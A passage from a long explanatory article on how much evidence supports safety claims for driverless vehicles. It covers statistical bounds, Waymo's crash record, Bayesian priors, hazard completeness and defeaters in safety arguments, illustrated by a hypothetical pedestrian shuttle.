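Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure "silly" in the exchange that Strigini was answering. Jones asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but as Strigini replied, Jones was addressing a different question. By the time 100,000 cars are on the road, somebody has already decided to release them. Statistics can show afterwards that most airliner types have had few accidents, but the certifying authority has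 to judge beforehand whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

Strigini accepts that all these figures assume an unchanging vehicle in unchanging conditions, and that this assumption is normally false. The calculation is still a useful check, because a developer who has too little evidence for a claim under these ideal conditions certainly has too little under real ones.

### What 271 million driverless miles can support

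Driverless fleets have now covered enough distance for some of these comparisons. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, weighting the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. On that basis, it reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected at the human rate.

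The serious-injury figure is based on only about 3 crashes, where about 58 would be expected at the human rate. Chance is still unlikely to explain the difference. Three observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine over that distance, which would still be a reduction of roughly 85% if the human rate is accurate.

Human crash figures are also uncertain, since about a third of injury crashes go unreported to police. Waymo corrects its human benchmark for this when it compares all injuries. Without the correction, the reduction relative to human drivers would still be about three-quarters.

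Waymo produced these figures about its own cars, although it takes the crashes from legally required reports and publishes the data. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which is close to Waymo's own injury figure. The results varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless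 mileage.

Together, the two analyses give good support to a claim about the past: over these miles, in these cities, Waymo's cars were in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Several nearby claims go further than the data:

- *That the cars cause fewer deaths.* At the 2024 US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the rule of three asks for 250 million miles, which Waymo has passed. But the rule applies only to a record without a single death, and one fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 395 million, whoever caused it. The national rate is also a poor benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets only. Waymo itself says that it has not driven enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.
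- *That the current software is as good as the record.* The miles come from many releases. Waymo pools them because smaller groups would give weaker statistics.
- *That the cars would do as well elsewhere.* None of the cities has appreciable snow. The comparison also makes no adjustment for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.
- *That the cars have no serious fault.* Waymo knew of no collisions from the school-bus fault described earlier, so crash statistics would not have revealed it.

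Waymo similarly uses the crash comparison as a check after deployment and relies on its safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

Waymo's record would give the shuttle's developer little evidence. It comes from a different vehicle and is measured in injuries per mile, whereas the shuttle's target is a rate of failures to yield per encounter. Most failures to yield injure nobody, because the pedestrian stops or jumps out of the way.

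### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/n rule leaves out what the developer knew before the tests. A shuttle with a separate, thoroughly verified emergency brake gets the same bound as one without. Bayesian inference can include such knowledge. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and multiplies each probability by the chance that a shuttle with that failure rate would produce the observed record. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the *posterior*, the assessor's updated probabilities.

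The prior is hard to choose. The seemingly neutral choice of treating all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely implies, before any test, an even chance that the shuttle fails in more than half of its encounters, which nobody believes about a vehicle ready for trials. Other standard priors also contain assumptions that nobody has argued for, and when the data include few or no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the conclusion.

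Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend, and the method finds, among all the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that leads to the lowest confidence in the claim. In the version that Zhao and colleagues applied to driverless vehicles, the assessor supplies two things:

- a probability θ that the vehicle meets an engineering goal g, which is stricter than the bound b that the developer wants to claim;
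- a lowest believable failure rate, since even perfect software cannot prevent a tyre from bursting.

If the tests contain no failures, the worst prior is easy to describe. It places the probability θ exactly at the goal, so that the vehicle is no better than the assessor's belief requires. It places the rest just above the bound, where a vehicle is bad enough to make the claim false and has the best chance of passing the tests anyway. After n clean tests, the confidence that the failure rate is within the bound is at least

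θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

For the shuttle, let the bound be 1 in 10,000 and the engineering goal 1 in a million. The formula then gives these results:

| Prior confidence that the shuttle meets its goal | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after 30,000 clean encounters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7,500 | 99% |
| 50% | 29,700 | 95% |
| 10% | 51,900 | 68% |

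Zhao and colleagues applied the same method to the 275-million-mile problem. Their engineering goal was a vehicle 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the vehicle meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is 10% confident beforehand needs 476 million miles.

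The method requires much more driving when the test record includes deaths. In another of their examples, the developer wants to claim a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, and the conservative Bayesian one requires about 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about how far below the goal the failure rate might be.

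A cautious assumption at one point in such a calculation does not guarantee a cautious result. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one measure, such as the expected failure rate, is not the worst for another, such as confidence in a bound, and that confusing the two makes the result too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found a similar problem with data. They consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by not intervening when it should. If the log records only that a failure occurred, an assessor who tries to be cautious about the missing detail may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The shuttle's log should therefore distinguish unnecessary braking from failure to brake for a person.

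### Does the prior carry the argument?

The difference between 69 million and 476 million miles comes entirely from what the assessor believed before testing began. A critic can fairly say that the mileage depends mostly on this prior, and that a developer under time pressure will always find reasons to be 90% confident.

Strigini, who helped develop the method, accepts that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on the confidence one can have beforehand. But he replies that leaving out prior knowledge is also unrealistic, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, and those precautions are evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest where a figure like 90% could come from. A driverless vehicle can have a simple safety subsystem, built without machine learning, that brings it to a stop, and engineers can verify that subsystem by established methods. The assessor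 could then ask how many similar subsystems, verified in a similar way, proved free of dangerous faults after long use.

This reply justifies using a prior, but not any particular number. Driverless vehicles have hardly any historical record to compare against yet, because few designs have been in service for long. A simple subsystem also protects people only if it chooses the right response, and the Cruise car chose the wrong one when it pulled over. Before its vehicle has driven on a public road, a developer starting at 90% would have to defend high confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver, and that may be harder than driving the extra miles.

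The method makes the disagreement specific. An assessor who finds 90% too generous can enter 50% and see that the shuttle needs 29,700 failure-free encounters instead of 7,500. The assessor also has to check that no evidence is counted twice. If the developer became 90% confident because of the first 10,000 test encounters, those encounters are already in the prior and cannot also count toward n.

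### Ways to need less testing

Much recent work tries to reach the same confidence with fewer miles, and each method does so by adding an assumption. In the shuttle's night-time problem, if the developer could establish by some other argument that the shuttle never fails by day, 6,000 night encounters without a failure would be enough for the overall target. The developer could then skip 24,000 daytime tests. But the night encounters provide no evidence that the shuttle never fails by day.

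Importance sampling is one refinement of this idea. Engineers test dangerous situations far more often than these occur, then correct the result for their true frequency. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this type typically need a fully specified prior, detailed failure data, or a validated model of traffic or of the simulation. An error in the assumed frequencies, such as the share of night encounters, would carry over directly into the bound.

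Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed the known ways to shorten road testing under ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking. Their baseline was an automatic emergency brake that might brake for no reason. Even this baseline requires assuming that such events occur independently, one at a time, and at a constant average rate per mile. For each method, they examined whether engineers could quantify the saving, what might invalidate the results, and what was missing from the justification. Several methods looked promising, but all had gaps in their justification or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing. A car-parts supplier that would benefit from shorter tests funded the work, which makes this negative result more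 credible.

Passing the hardest tests does not guarantee that a system can handle easier cases, although developers commonly assume it does. The shuttle might stop for someone who steps out 15 metres ahead but not for someone 25 metres ahead. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most could pass a critical test and still fail a less critical one. Most could also complete a manoeuvre from one starting point but fail to complete it from an intermediate point along the way. Commercial systems may be more consistent, but a developer who wants to skip the easier tests would have to show that. Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to be consistent in both ways, which would make testing much simpler.

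They also warn against tests that are too easy. A car that meets a green light at a convenient distance passes the test whether or not it has detected the light. Similarly, in many of the shuttle's 30,000 encounters, the pedestrian may have crossed before the shuttle needed to slow down. If such encounters are more common in the tests than in service, the test record is weaker evidence of safety than its length suggests.

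Another approach requires the same total amount of evidence but changes when the developer has to collect it. Salako and Muhammad describe work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small fleet starts with limited exposure and grows as safe operation accumulates. At each stage the developer claims only that the fleet will probably avoid failures over a limited period ahead, which takes less evidence than a claim about its whole service life. The approach also assumes, partly as an ethical judgment, that it is acceptable for the people who meet the first vehicles to bear a risk that later evidence will reduce for others.

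### What a software update does to the count

The 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate is the same in all n trials, but a software update may change it. If the developer replaced the braking software after 20,000 encounters, as in the earlier example, only 10,000 of the failure-free encounters involve the new version. On their own, they give a bound of about 1 in 3,300, three times the target.

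Discarding the first 20,000 seems wasteful if the update was meant as an improvement, but counting them in full assumes that the new version is certainly no worse. Zhao and colleagues worked out what lies between these options by adding one more belief to their model, the probability that the new version is at least as safe as the old. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The further clean miles that the new version needs for the same claim then depend on that probability:

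- If the assessor is certain that it is no worse, it needs none.
- If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million.
- If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is more than twice the 69 million that the old version needed starting from zero. The old version needed less because the assessor had 90% prior confidence that it met its engineering goal. The assessor has expressed only a weaker belief about the new version, that it is probably no worse than the old one. If the evidence for the engineering goal also applies to the new version, the developer should say so and may do better by assessing that version afresh.

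The shuttle shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Suppose the old version had completed all 30,000 encounters, and the assessor was 90% confident that it met its goal of 1 in a million. If the assessor is 99% sure that an update does no harm, no further encounters are needed. If the assessor is only 90% sure, the same formula gives about 9,500 further encounters, and at 80% it gives about 17,600. A new version that inherits the strong prior needs 7,500.

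Evidence from an earlier version or operating area helps only up to a point. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a vehicle that moves to an area where adverse situations make up 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, confidence in the claim is 84% without any earlier record and 90% with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area. Adding more scenarios from the old area barely raises this further, because they cannot remove the doubt about whether the new area is no more dangerous. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, a very long record can even lower confidence in the new version, because such a record makes it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally good and that the update made it worse.

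Frequent updates therefore limit which claims a fleet can support for any one version. If a fleet drove four million miles a week and kept each release for two months, every release would collect about 35 million miles. At Waymo's benchmark rates, human drivers would have about 130 injury crashes over that distance, about 7 of them with serious injuries, which is enough to reveal a large difference between a release and human drivers. They would cause fewer than one death on average, so no release would drive far enough to support a claim about deaths from its record alone.

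The developer needs evidence that the update does no harm. A good average is not enough, because an update can make the vehicle safer overall but less safe in one situation, such as meeting a stopped school bus. The developer can replay recorded encounters through the new software and look for changes in behaviour, but recordings include only situations that have already occurred, and they don't show how people would have reacted to a shuttle that behaved differently.

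## How can one check that no hazard or situation has been left out?

An argument that goes through a list of hazards needs a side claim that the list is complete. Suppose the shuttle's developer has listed 80 ways in which a pedestrian can come into its path and has good evidence that the shuttle yields in all 80. If there is an 81st, the conclusion that the shuttle always yields can be false even though that evidence is sound.

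A developer can prove that some lists are complete. For example, three switches with two positions each have exactly eight combined settings, because the definition of the switches determines every possible setting. No such definition covers what can happen on a street, and Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, call the number of scenarios that a vehicle may meet in its lifetime "virtually infinite". In an open environment, the developer can only support the side claim that nothing is missing, by searching in ways that would probably have revealed a gap. The strength of that support depends on what each kind of search can miss.

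### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, treats unknown scenarios as a separate problem. It attributes these hazards to a weakness in the system's specification or performance and a "triggering condition" that activates it (ISO, 2022). In one example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The weakness is poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. Engineers may not yet know about a weakness.

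The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can test the known hazardous scenarios one by one. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that a test that uncovers a new danger moves it from the unknown hazardous area to the known one, where engineers can deal with it. The person lying in the road became a known hazard when somebody first thought of the possibility.

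This scheme makes the gap explicit but does not measure its size. Nobody can count the scenarios in the unknown hazardous area, so a developer who has found 20 new dangers cannot tell from that alone whether few or many remain.

### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis replaces brainstorming with fixed prompts. One widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the commands that control a system. For each command, analysts ask whether it could be dangerous to withhold it, give it, give it too early or too late, end it too soon, or continue it too long. For the shuttle's brakes, these prompts lead analysts to cases such as releasing the brakes while someone is still in front of the vehicle, or braking hard while passengers are standing.

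Cruise's car had a command to pull over after some collisions. Analysts using STPA's prompts would have had to ask when pulling over could be dangerous, and one answer is "when a person is under the car", though that answer is easy to give after the accident. The prompts cover every command in the analysts' diagram, but the analysts still have to think of the circumstances themselves, and they may have left a command out of the diagram. STPA can also produce a great many scenarios, and Hodge and colleagues note that only a small share of them are rare or extreme.

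*Managing Epistemic Uncertainties in the Underlying Models of Safety Assessment* (Leong, 2018) observes that safety assessments tend to ignore uncertainties that nobody has identified. Having two teams do the same analysis separately can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose the first team lists 40 hazards, the second lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all hazards, there are 50 in total. Together the teams have listed 46, so about four are missing.

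Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two catches are independent. Two teams of engineers with similar training will tend to think of the same hazards and overlook the same ones, so the number of missing hazards is probably higher than four.

### The four-state model

MISRA, a consortium that publishes guidelines for safety-related vehicle software, has proposed a check that is complete by construction. In *A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)*, Birch, Blackburn and colleagues (2020) define states by whether the automated driving function is active and whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain. These two yes-or-no questions have only four possible combinations of answers, so the four states cover every case.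 The developer makes a safety argument for each state and for the eight transitions in which one answer changes. Birch and colleagues leave out transitions in which both answers change at exactly the same moment, because these are very unlikely.

Their own example is a feature that takes over from a human driver in traffic jams. For the shuttle, the states might lead to these claims:

| State | Example | Claim the developer needs |
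| --- | --- | --- |
| Active, inside the domain | Normal service | The shuttle yields to pedestrians |
| Active, outside the domain | Snow starts to fall between two stops | The shuttle notices the snow and stops somewhere safe |
| Inactive, inside the domain | The shuttle waits at a stop at noon, switched off | It does not move off when switched on if a child is standing in front of it |
| Inactive, outside the domain | The shuttle is in the depot at midnight | Nobody can start the service before 6 a.m. |

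The second row is the easiest to overlook, because a developer who thinks only about service inside the domain will never consider what happens when the domain ends mid-trip. Unlike a traffic-jam feature, the shuttle has no driver to hand control back to.

The model guarantees completeness only for the four states, and does not help with listing the pedestrians that the shuttle may meet in the first. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) presents the model as an aid to reasoning about completeness. The document also splits a claim about road transport into claims about the vehicle, the people in it and the supporting services, and warns that meeting all three need not establish the overall claim. The parts may interact in unexpected ways, or one organisation may rely on a false assumption about another. For example, the shuttle's developer might assume that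 the town keeps the lamps at crossings working, while the town assumes that the shuttle can see in the dark. According to MISRA, no single organisation is responsible for finding such mismatches.

### Causal models

A list of separate hazards can also miss dangerous combinations. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends building causal models of the system and its environment, which would allow more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a formal, computer-checkable version that combines fixed constraints, probabilities and causal relations.

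A structural causal model is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on its causes. In a simple model of the shuttle, light and clothing determine how far away it detects a person, while speed and road surface determine its stopping distance. It fails to yield if the stopping distance is longer than the detection distance. Suppose it detects a person in a light coat at 25 metres and one in a dark coat at 14, and needs 11 metres to stop on a dry road and 16 on wet leaves. It can stop in time for a dark coat on a dry road and for a light coat on wet leaves, but not for a dark coat on wet leaves. A developer who lists "dark clothing" and "wet leaves" as separate hazards might test each alone and consider both solved. With the model, an engineer can calculate the outcome for every combination.

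Such a calculation covers only the variables in the model. If nobody included low sun shining into the camera, no combination of the other variables will reveal it. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that the same is true of the models AI systems use to predict their surroundings, because more accurate probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model cannot represent. It therefore recommends checking during operation whether current evidence still supports the model's premises, and gathering more information or holding back from action when it doesn't.

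The shuttle's developer can similarly use mismatches to find missing variables. If the shuttle detects the same dummy in the same light at 25 metres one evening and at 12 metres the next, the model probably lacks a variable. This method can reveal only variables that have already affected a measurement.

### Coverage of the operational design domain

Another approach is to divide the operational design domain into classes and count how many the tests cover. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) gives an example with three features, each present or absent, which produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. A set of test drives that contains only one class therefore has 12.5% coverage. Some combinations are impossible, such as overtaking on a road with a single lane, and arranging the features in a tree removes these from the count.

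The number of classes doubles with each independent feature. With 20 features there are more than a million, and the shuttle's 30,000 encounters could cover at most 3% of them. The developer could instead require every pair of feature values to occur together at least once. There are only 760 such pairs, but covering them all can still miss a danger that arises only when three features combine, such as a child stepping out from behind a van after dark.

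A developer can also raise the coverage score by using broader classes. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) points out that full coverage is easy to reach if the only categories are "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road". But coverage looks lower than it is when software fails to recognise some scenarios in the recordings.

A more basic objection is that coverage measures only what somebody thought to classify, so a test plan that never varies clothing can still reach 100%. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* against methods that label scenarios with predefined tags, which depend heavily on expert knowledge and cannot detect a scenario that the tags do not describe.

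One approach is to derive the classes from data. Experts usually write the operational design domain by hand early in development, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) presents a mathematical method for deriving it from data alone. Roßberg and colleagues let a neural network sort traffic into categories. Such methods don't depend on what experts can imagine, but they are still limited by what the recordings contain. Roßberg and colleagues' network received only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles over three seconds, so it could not distinguish a clear road from one with a mattress on it unless the vehicles moved differently.

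Developers can also pool their recordings. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects that link scenario databases from different organisations and countries so that a developer can search them together. Pooling helps cover situations that are rare in one country and common in another, but not details that every database omits.

A third reply is to narrow the domain. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA argues in its *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) that tests in Greenwich and Coventry should not justify approval for an untested route in Milton Keynes, because roads vary too much for "go-anywhere" approval to be practicable in the foreseeable future. Even on a fixed route, though, the list of things people might do is open-ended.

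The developer can also make safety depend less on the list being complete. A shuttle that brakes for any solid object in its path does not have to recognise a person lying down as a person. The developer then has to ask when the sensors might miss a solid object or misjudge its position. This question is narrower than asking what might be in the road, but it is still open. In the Cruise crash, the car's software placed the pedestrian beside the car when she was in front of it.

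### How many scenarios are enough?

Once scenarios are sorted into categories, a developer can calculate how much data it would take to see every category. Roßberg and colleagues did this with drone recordings of German motorways. They trained their network on 9,841 short scenarios and produced three catalogues, with 64, 128 and 253 categories. They added one imaginary category to each catalogue, with a chosen frequency, to represent something the data had missed. They then simulated drawing scenarios at random until every category had appeared. Working out how many draws this takes is known as the coupon collector's problem, after people who buy packets to collect a full set of the coupons inside.

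The table shows how many scenarios they needed to be 95% sure of a full set:

| Frequency of the imaginary category | 64 known categories | 128 known categories | 253 known categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

Most of these numbers are close to the 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 that the rule of three would give for the imaginary category alone. The large exceptions are the two finer catalogues in the first row, probably because finer sorting creates very rare known categories. A category with a single scenario out of 9,841 takes about 29,500 draws to find again with 95% certainty. The amount of data needed therefore depends on how finely the network sorts, and Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. Hauer and colleagues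 (2019) had earlier suggested, using artificial data, that this number makes no difference.

The figures need two further qualifications. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, so their frequencies differ from those on real motorways. The calculation also assumes only one unknown category. If there were 100, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, a collection of 30,000 scenarios would miss about five of the categories on average.

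*Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) instead plots how coverage grows as scenarios accumulate and estimates where the curve will level off. By this method, inD, a public dataset of traffic at German intersections, is 81.52% complete. But that percentage refers only to combinations of the speeds at which road users enter and leave the scene, so a dataset could reach 100% without including anyone in a wheelchair.

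### The chance that the next case is new

Even if each unseen kind of encounter is very rare, together they may be common. A thousand kinds that each occur once in a million encounters add up to one encounter in a thousand. The developer therefore needs to estimate the total frequency of all unseen kinds.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a problem of this sort while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. Good published the resulting estimate in 1953:

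chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases)

Removing one case at random from the record shows why this estimate works. The removed case's kind is missing from the remaining cases only if it occurred exactly once. The share of such cases is the number of kinds seen once divided by the total number of cases, and the next case should be about as likely to be of a new kind.

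Suppose that 60 kinds of encounter occurred exactly once in the shuttle's 30,000 test encounters, such as a man walking backwards while filming and two people carrying a wardrobe. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is then 60/30,000, or 0.2%. At 200 encounters a day, the shuttle would meet a new kind every two and a half days on average. If it failed to yield in 5% of these encounters, its failure rate from new kinds alone would be 0.2% × 5%, or 1 in 10,000. That is the whole allowance, so any further failures in familiar situations would exceed it.

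The best evidence of how the shuttle handles new kinds of encounter is its performance in those 60 one-off encounters. It passed all of them, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/60, also 5%, on its failure rate in new kinds of encounter. The test record is only just long enough to rule out a higher rate. Repeating familiar encounters on a test track would not lower this bound, but staging unfamiliar ones might, especially if people outside the development team invented them.

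The estimate assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same conditions as service. If the developer tested only in summer, it doesn't cover kinds that occur only in winter. Related cases also distort it. A street festival might bring 40 people on stilts in one evening, and that kind would count as seen 40 times even though it came from a single event. The developer can reduce this problem by counting days instead of encounters. If the tests lasted 150 days and 75 kinds appeared on only one day, the developer should expect the shuttle to meet a new kind every second day.

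Chance also adds error. According to *NOVA* (2026), the general guarantees allow an error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases. For 30,000 cases, that is about 0.6 percentage points, three times the estimate. The allowed error is this large because the guarantees have to hold for any distribution of kinds. If another 30 kinds occurred exactly twice, a standard large-sample formula would give a narrower range of about 0.13% to 0.27%.

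The estimate depends most on how the developer defines a kind. Merging the 60 one-off kinds into broader ones, such as "person with a large object", might leave only 6 and reduce the estimate to 0.02%, while splitting every kind by coat colour might produce 600 and raise it to 2%. The developer should fix the definition before looking at the results, so that it can't be chosen to produce a preferred estimate, and should distinguish kinds by features that could affect the shuttle's behaviour.

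*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* uses a version of the estimate that counts only kinds of interest. If 15 of the 60 kinds seen once required the shuttle to brake, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind that requires braking is about 15/30,000, or 0.05%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations for which a machine-learning system has some examples but too few to be reliable. If the shuttle's tests also included 20 kinds seen three times, besides the 60 seen once and the 30 seen twice, kinds seen at most twice would make up about (60 + 2 × 30 + 3 × 20)/30,000 of future encounters, or 0.6%.

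### Automated search for edge cases

Developers can search for rare situations in simulation instead of waiting for them to occur. Hodge and colleagues built a search that uses AI agents and runs on a laptop. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a room without hitting obstacles. One language model designed a layout of tiles and obstacles, and a second criticised it. After the robot attempted the refined layout, the first model used the results either to vary a layout that had caused trouble or to try something new.

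The agents found more failures than random generation did. The worst layout had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. In 50 runs the robot had 89 collisions, ran out of time 15 times and went to the wrong tile 7 times. But the agents covered fewer of the possible layouts. They tended to produce patterns such as circles and blocking lines, and usually placed as many obstacles as allowed. Random generation also found one severe failure by chance. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods, and switching between language models to increase variety. The study has no absolute measure of coverage.

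A search like this can prove that a hazard exists, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The shuttle's developer could test the search by putting ten old software faults back into a copy of the system and counting how many it finds. If it finds nine, a later search that finds nothing is fairly good evidence that few similar faults remain, but it is weak evidence if the search found only two.

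The simulator also limits which situations can be tested. If it contains only upright pedestrians, no rearrangement of them will produce one lying in the road. A language model might describe that situation, but someone would have to add it to the simulator before the shuttle could be tested on it.

### "Reasonably foreseeable" as a stopping point

The search for missing hazards and situations could go on forever, so a developer needs a reason to stop. A 2021 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires that the system cause no "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions, but gives no numerical criteria. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) count a scenario as reasonably foreseeable if its expected frequency is above a chosen threshold, and a collision as preventable if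 a skilled and attentive human driver would avoid it.

They applied the method to 63 hours of driving, in which 20 people each drove a 50-kilometre route six times. The recordings contained 1,300 cases of the vehicle ahead braking, 297 of a vehicle cutting in and 291 of the driver approaching a slower vehicle. For each category, they estimated how the details varied and then looked for limits that real traffic would exceed only once in a given number of hours.

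For a vehicle braking ahead, the limit was a deceleration of 3.0 m/s² if traffic may exceed it once in 10 hours, and 5.4 m/s² if once in 100 hours. A second statistical method, which used only the hardest tenth of the braking cases, gave 2.3 and 3.4 m/s². Whether a driver should foresee braking at 5 m/s² therefore depends on both the chosen frequency and the method. The results probably differ partly because the data cover only 63 hours, so both methods have to extrapolate to an event that happens once in 100 hours.

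These thresholds illustrate the method and would be much too high for the shuttle. Its target allows one failure to yield in 50 days, which is 800 hours at 16 hours a day. If the developer ignored events that happen once in 100 hours and the shuttle failed to yield in all of them, it would fail eight times as often as the target allows. The developer would need a threshold well below once in 800 hours, divided among all categories of encounter, and far more than 63 hours of recordings to estimate rates that low.

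Frequency should not be the only criterion for leaving a situation out, either. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) gives the example of a car failing to detect a zebra on a zebra crossing, an event so unlikely that a developer might accept the risk. A person lying in the road is also rare, but rarity alone would not justify leaving that case out, because failing to stop would probably be fatal and an attentive human driver could often avoid the collision.

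De Gelder and Op den Camp assume that every scenario in the operational design domain belongs to at least one category. A developer can use their threshold to decide the hardest braking by another vehicle to prepare for, but not to justify ending the search for new categories. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop. For example, the developer might continue until failures in new kinds of encounter could use up no more than a tenth of the allowance, even if the shuttle failed in 5% of those encounters. New kinds would then have to make up no more than 0.02% of encounters, a tenth of the present estimate. The developer should keep counting once the shuttle is in service, because new kinds of encounter will continue to occur in the town.

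## How can the argument itself be searched for gaps?

Some gaps, such as the missing premise about the shuttle's new braking software, are in the argument rather than in the list of hazards. To find them, someone has to go through the argument claim by claim and look for reasons to doubt it. Safety engineers call such a reason a *defeater*, a term borrowed from philosophy. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) compares a defeater, which is a way for the argument to fail, to a hazard, which is a way for the system to fail. Some defeaters also reveal hazards that nobody had considered.

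### Three kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock separated reasons to think a conclusion false from reasons to think that the premises don't support it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, add doubts about the evidence. They illustrate the three kinds with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. Tweety is a penguin.
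- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence or premise. Tweety is actually a bat.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason why the conclusion may not follow even if the premise is true. Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is too young to do so.

A reviewer can use the three kinds as prompts, looking for counterexamples to each claim, flaws in each piece of evidence, and conditions under which each argument step would fail. For the shuttle, such a search might produce these three defeaters, each with an answer from the developer and a challenge to that answer:

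- *Rebutting, against the claim that the shuttle will fail to yield in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters:* at a public demonstration, it did not stop for a woman pushing a bicycle.
  - Answer: a dirty camera lens caused the failure. The tests included 60 people pushing bicycles, and the shuttle yielded to all of them.
  - Challenge: lenses will get dirty in service too, and engineers cleaned them every morning during the tests.
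- *Undermining, against the test logs:* the logging computer sometimes restarted, and a failure to yield could have gone unrecorded.
  - Answer: a separate video recorder covered every restart. The gaps lasted 40 minutes in total and contained eight encounters, in all of which the shuttle yielded.
  - Challenge: whatever stopped the computer may have stopped the recorder as well.
- *Undercutting, against the step from tests to service:* pedestrians may have been more careful because they could see an attendant in the front seat.
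  - Answer: in 3,000 encounters with the attendant out of sight, people stepped out no more often.
  - Challenge: those encounters all took place in the shuttle's first month, when people were still wary of it.

The challenge about the lens succeeds. If a lens is dirty on one day in 100, and on those days the shuttle fails to yield to one person in ten, dirt alone causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, which is ten times the target. The developer has to change the shuttle, for example by adding a check that keeps it at its stop until someone cleans the lens, and then revise the argument to reflect the change.

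The challenge about the recorder fails if the recorder has its own battery and its video runs without a break through every restart. That settles the doubt about the logs in the developer's favour.

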